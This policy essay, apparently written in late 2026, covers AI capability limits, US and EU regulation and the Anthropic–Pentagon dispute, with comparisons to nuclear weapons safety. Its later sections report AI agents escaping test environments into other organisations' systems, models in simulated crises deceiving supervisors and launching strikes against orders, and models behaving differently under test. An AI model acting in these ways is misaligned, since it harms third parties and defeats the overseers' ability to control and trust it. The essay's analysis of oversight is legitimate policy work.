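
By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for a slower race, as Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps:

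1. give outside evaluators permanent access to each company, much like an employee's;
2. agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
3. seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Working with evaluators means giving up some privacy and convenience, but it need not slow a company down much. The second step would slow development, so Amodei wanted the other developers to take it too, so that they could all gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

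On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal resembles the one-in-a-million rule for nuclear weapons, which kept a careful laboratory from losing work to a careless one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules for the same reason, to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

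Developers who share a limit need a common way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, on geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss because it measures what a model has learned in the first stage of training, when it processes huge amounts of text.

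Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, knowing where rivals stand makes teams less careful. But the model doesn't include agreements, and companies can hardly keep to a common limit if they hide how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

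Kaplan responded for Anthropic four days after the Altman–Brockman proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes them.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on how low a model's loss can go could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

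A developer could also cheat by changing how it trains a model. This might make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so the developer could stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. Tests of cluster munitions on firm ground could be misleading in a similar way.

Kaplan's third objection is that the limit might make AI less safe. Companies that could not improve the first stage of training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that developers could use the time to look for better training methods. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track a finished model's overall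 capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights, those built on base models of equal perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, four years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as two years without one. The cap would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would work harder on whatever it didn't restrict. Kaplan is right that a cap is an incomplete measure, but it might still provide a useful amount of extra time.

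The larger weakness is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Carl Walske was able to enforce his limits for nuclear weapons on the Army's Sprint missile because he was still in office and ready to insist on them. Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, and Anthropic has begun to work with them, but they have no power to stop a company that exceeds the limit.

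## What governments require of AI developers, and where the weapons comparison fails

Enforcing a shared limit on AI requires somebody with authority over every developer. For the nuclear weapons in Europe, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited the bases and found the problem, the president ordered the locks, and the AEC's laboratories built them. As of late 2026, the United States has no close equivalent for AI. The president has shown that he can get a model withdrawn, but his administration keeps its standards secret. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. Most of the engineers who could build a safeguard work for the companies.

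### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a developer may then ask whether the framework covers its unreleased model.

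An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House invited executives to a signing ceremony and canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Opponents objected most loudly that the review would slow American developers in their race with China. The final order also assigned the review to the security agencies instead of the civilian standards office that had evaluated models until then.

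One clause bars reading the order as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute permitting it.

Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. As *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

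A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 had led to export controls on its latest models (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Critics saw no consistent rule behind the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as apparently a response to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, made without formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. Because the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting for safety or out of hostility.

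The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a "strained fit". The rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, and the department's own export bureau has said potential access does not count as a release. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

The threat also affected OpenAI's next release. At the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a general release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

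That conclusion is persuasive for the largest developers. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for three weeks will probably treat a request as an order. But a normal license comes with a published standard and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has not released it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's report, observed in an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

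Most of the documents about the locks were classified in the 1960s too, but Holifield and his colleagues could question the officials and generals responsible in closed meetings. Several senators have had to write to the administration to ask what the AI framework contains. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that, with no outside check, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a favored rival's.

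### What the companies promised in September

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
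- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes what the others find.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI down.

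The accord initially had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

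On paper, the four layers resemble SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, which also separates the people who do the work from the people who check it. But a submarine without the required evidence may not dive to its full depth, whereas the accord lets a company release its model even if the auditor finds serious faults. The auditors could still matter if companies publish the findings or Congress later gives them legal force. The accord itself acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law.

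### What three bills would make developers bear

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
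|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Condition for release | The model meets federal safety standards | The government approves the model beforehand | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would require the most obvious sacrifice, because a developer could not sell a new model until it had permission. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models even before a developer used them internally, which matters because an unreleased model can still do damage inside the company. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, in effect banning fully automated AI research. A shared limit on capability growth is close to what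 Altman and Amodei have asked for.

The same bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Nuclear weapons programs had no real equivalent. The people under the bombers' flight paths bore a risk that never appeared in the Air Force's budget. In a hypothetical case, a $3 million safeguard halves a 1 percent chance that an AI agent does $1 billion of damage to another company. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of expected damage. A developer that will not have to pay for the damage saves $3 million by leaving the safeguard out, while a liable developer can expect to gain $2 million by including it. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

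The FRONTIER Act requires the least. The original version, which two Republicans introduced in July, focused on audits, incident reports and published descriptions of each model, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but the revised version would leave those rules in place.

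Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three bills, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Trump has resisted new rules. Even if it passes, the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June and was selling GPT-6 Astra 11 weeks later. At that pace, a developer could release about seven more generations of models before those measures took effect.

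### Binding rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law does not require approval before release, but the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

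The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators like this threshold because they can measure it. American officials also chose a measurable quantity in 1958, when they capped the plutonium in each storage area. But plutonium disperses in much the same way whoever stores it, whereas two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. Tech Policy Press points out that a limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and that later training that uses little computing can change a model's abilities without crossing the threshold. It recommends using such a number only to decide which models need closer testing.

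### The Pentagon refuses a supplier's limits

Some officials demanded more safeguards on Anthropic's public models while others were punishing the company for wanting limits on military use. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

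Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that AI could combine scattered records into a kind of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said that they did not intend the uses Anthropic feared and that a private company should not decide how the military operates.

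Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

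Kennedy's locks moved control from officers to the president, whereas Anthropic's limits would have moved some control from the government to a company. The Pentagon's objection is therefore stronger in principle than the Joint Chiefs' was, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. The appeals court's reasoning also has a precedent in Pakistan, where officials feared that American-made locks might contain a hidden switch.

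But a manufacturer is well placed to make judgments like Anthropic's about reliability. Sandia's engineers told the Air Force that bypassing a safety component on the B61-5 bomb was unwise, but they could not prevent it. The government overruled them without trying to ruin the laboratory. Congress could settle the dispute over Claude by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law, which would answer the complaint that a company was setting policy.

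### A bomb does not look for a way out

The designers of nuclear safety devices worried about accidents such as fires, crashes and faulty wires. A strong link protects a bomb only against accidents, since anyone who knew the signal that operates it could send it. An AI agent, however, may search for a way past its restrictions. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers gives a poor estimate of the overall risk when the same agent can study all of them.

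Weapons engineers had some experience with intelligent opponents, because they designed use controls on the assumption that a thief or rogue officer would try to get around the lock. AI control resembles this work more than it resembles protecting weapons from fire. But a permissive action link (PAL) only had to keep an unauthorized person from using a weapon. With an AI agent, the system that needs restraining is also the product the customer wants to use freely.

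Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the comparison for a different reason. They argue that AI is not a weapon but supports decisions or automates tasks, so engineers should examine the whole system that contains it. This is good advice for a targeting aid, because the designer can put a person or an ordinary mechanical interlock between the model and the missile. They also dismissed claims about models acting on their own as speculative, but the incidents of 2026 have made that part of their argument outdated.

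Military use makes the danger more serious. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 language models in simulated crises. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. A warhead cannot deceive or disobey the people in charge of it. The experiment reveals little about how often current systems would do so, because the models are now old and the crises were artificial.

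### The state bought every bomb and paid for the locks

The government was the only lawful customer for an American nuclear weapon, and it owned the laboratories' designs. When Kennedy ordered the locks, the AEC paid for them and no manufacturer lost a sale. He also didn't need a new law, because the weapons were government property. AI developers, by contrast, pay for their own safeguards and sell mostly to private customers, who can switch to a rival. The administration had to rely on a broad reading of an export law to control these developers.

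Governments have long imposed safety rules on private manufacturers of dangerous products. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until regulators have certified the design. Every manufacturer needs the certificate, so none loses business to a less careful rival by meeting the requirements. In this respect, aviation is a better model for AI than weapons programs are. A government could also pay for some safeguards, such as protection against theft by foreign spies, which benefits the public as well as the company.

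The difficulty is deciding what to certify. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no certificate covers vehicles in general. A language model that writes code, advises patients and plans deliveries has uses almost as varied as those of vehicles in general, so it is hard to choose the requirements it should meet.

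### How safe is safe enough

Weapon designers had a number to meet, set by Carl Walske's limits, and could show skeptics burned hardware as evidence. Arms control inspectors could also rely on physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can detect an AI system's harmful behavior before it happens. Research into the internal workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

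Khlaaf and Myers West think a more basic step is missing, namely a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found the mathematical study of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed that no one's risk of death should exceed one in 10,000 per year, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. If everyone in a country of 330 million faced the same risk, the upper limit would allow 33,000 deaths a year and the target about three. An engineer can estimate where a reactor falls in that range, but Starr believed that in a democracy, society's representatives should decide what risk to accept.

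By this standard, AI companies decide too much themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse them of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using terms from safety engineering but changing their definitions. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a limit somebody has already set for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the limit. Other companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event must be.

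Khlaaf and Myers West point to an alternative, the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column adds the number of consecutive successes that would give 95 percent confidence that a system meets the limit.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
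|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Even the strictest level permits failure a hundred times as often as Walske's limit for accidents did. A computer can easily run 30,000 trials of software without destroying anything. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they may not. An attacker deliberately looks for requests that nobody tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. A safeguard could therefore pass all 30,000 trials and still fail on its first day in use.

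Their account of the Cold War is also too favorable. They write that Americans settled safety limits largely through democratic deliberation. That may be true of civilian reactors, but for nuclear weapons Walske set the main limits in a letter, he exempted the existing stockpile, and the Army at first applied his number in a way that suited it. The record does support their narrower point that whoever builds a system should not choose the limit alone, since Walske worked for the Pentagon and not for the laboratories that had to meet his limits.

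Their refusal to use human performance as a benchmark is more debatable. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict. But where an AI system might replace a person, such as an analyst reviewing surveillance images, a strict absolute limit could exclude a system that makes fewer fatal mistakes than the analyst. Nobody faced this choice with bombs, because warheads did not replace people whose safety record could serve as a benchmark.

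### Many developers and quick releases

Fujimoto and Benz repeat three contrasts that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Weapons are physical objects that need large factories, while AI is digital. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, so negotiators could finish an agreement before the technology changed much.

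These differences weaken any safeguard that covers only some developers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the government gave up on its June restrictions partly because customers could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could shift business to Chinese competitors. The Pentagon did not face this problem with locks on its bombs, because Strategic Air Command was not going to buy bombs from another country to avoid them.

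Speed helps in one respect, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can change a safeguard for every customer in a day. Sandia needed years to put better switches into thousands of bombs, and many were retired before they got them. In the June shutdown, Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide without visiting any sites. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

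### An off switch is not a lock

A permissive action link allows only a few people to use a weapon. The Commerce Department wanted similar control in June, when it tried to deny foreigners access to two models while keeping them available to Americans. Anthropic could only turn the models off. Better identity checks would bring the company closer to that kind of control, and AI companies already restrict some abilities to approved customers. But identity checks don't prevent an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for an approved user.

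The first PALs were also unproven when Kennedy ordered them, so imperfection is a poor reason to leave out the AI safeguards that exist. However, Taylor could tell Kennedy that Sandia's lock would delay a skilled intruder for two to four hours. AI developers can report how often hired testers get past their classifiers, but they have no comparable estimate of how long a capable model would need to get around the restrictions on it.
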